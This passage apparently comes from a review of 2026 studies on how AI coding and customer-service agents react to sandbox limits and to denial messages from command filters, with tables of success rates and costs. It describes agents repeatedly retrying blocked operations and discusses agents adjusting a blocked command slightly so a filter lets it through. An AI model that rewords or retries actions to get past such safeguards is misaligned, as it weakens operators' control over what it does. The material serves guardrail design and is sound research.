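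They ran 12 combinations of model and coding tool three times on each task, first without restrictions and then at two levels of strictness. The stricter level limited network access to a fixed list of sites, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. All 12 combinations solved fewer tasks at this level and cost more to run, but the damage took very different forms:

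| Model | Change in success rate | Change in cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | −7.1 points | +167.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −18.3 points | +21.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −18.0 points | +16.0% |

The restrictions made seven of the tasks impossible. The results for the other 82 show how the agents failed. All figures are percentages of runs.

| Outcome | No restrictions | Strictest level |
|---|---|---|
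| Success | 72.5 | 65.1 |
| Ran out of time | 12.0 | 16.4 |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8 | 15.5 |
| Stopped early | 2.4 | 2.7 |

The agents rarely gave up. They either kept working until time ran out or submitted something that failed the checks. Some hit the same restriction repeatedly. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 denied operations, compared with 1.4 for runs that hit a privilege limit.

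The restrictions also took away things the agents needed, so the missing explanations don't account for all of this. On the 50 tasks where the standard solution still worked, the success rate fell only from 73.8 to 71.8 per cent, which could be chance. On the 32 tasks that needed a different solution, it fell from 70.3 to 54.5 per cent and the average cost rose to about 2.6 times its original level. The lost capabilities seem to have mattered more than confusion about the errors. Davidovich and colleagues didn't test agents that received a policy message, so the study can't show how much a good explanation would have helped.

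The results suggest that a false block by a command filter adds little to the cost of a run when the agent has an easy substitute, but a great deal when it doesn't. An operator who checks only whether the agent finishes could miss that added cost. In 100 runs of one task with restrictions and 100 without, the success rate was about 84 per cent in both sets, but the median cost was nearly three times as high with restrictions.

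### Changing the message an agent reads

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared two denial messages. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, handled simulated customer-service tasks while a rule-based checker reviewed each action. One message reported only that the action hadn't been carried out. The other also identified the broken rule and included a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm.

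| Result over all five models | Bare denial | Rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions denied | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions later carried out properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The fuller message reduced repeated attempts and helped the agents correct more of their denied actions, though they still corrected fewer than one in ten. The increase in completed tasks could be chance (*p* = 0.13). The largest model completed fewer tasks with the fuller message, but it never received a denial in most of the tasks that account for the drop, so the message can't have caused those failures.

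These models are small, and their actions were steps such as exchanging an order, not shell commands. Still, this is some of the first evidence for Bolin's advice that people who write Codex rules should explain a rejection and suggest an alternative.

Larger models can be just as sensitive to wording. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) tested five GPT models with a rate-limit error, which a service returns when it has received too many requests. When the message was "Wait before retrying", the models recovered in 6 per cent of trials on average, and usually ended without trying again. When the message specified a wait of a few seconds and named the call to repeat, they recovered in 88 per cent. A rate limit isn't a denial, since the caller is expected to try again later.

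Where an error message appears in the conversation can also affect how a model responds to it. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested the same error text in different places in the conversation on 13 open models. When the failed call was deleted and only a note about it remained, Llama models often failed to stop when they should have. Keeping the failed call and adding the note as a new message avoided this. No arrangement was best for every model, so a developer who rewrites a filter's messages would need to test them on the model that will receive them.

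Woo and colleagues treat a permission denial as something the agent can't fix, and in their note they tell it to stop and inform the user. Anthropic tells the agent to look for a safer way. Stopping makes sense when the operator has ruled out the whole approach, but it wastes the operator's time when the filter has blocked a harmless command by mistake and the agent could get it through with a small change. A filter can't reliably return the right instruction unless it can distinguish these cases.

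In all these experiments, the messages that helped were specific and accurate. The researchers never gave an agent a specific but false reason of the kind Phantom gave. Agents that follow a correct hint closely might follow a false one just as closely, and change a part of the command unrelated to the danger.
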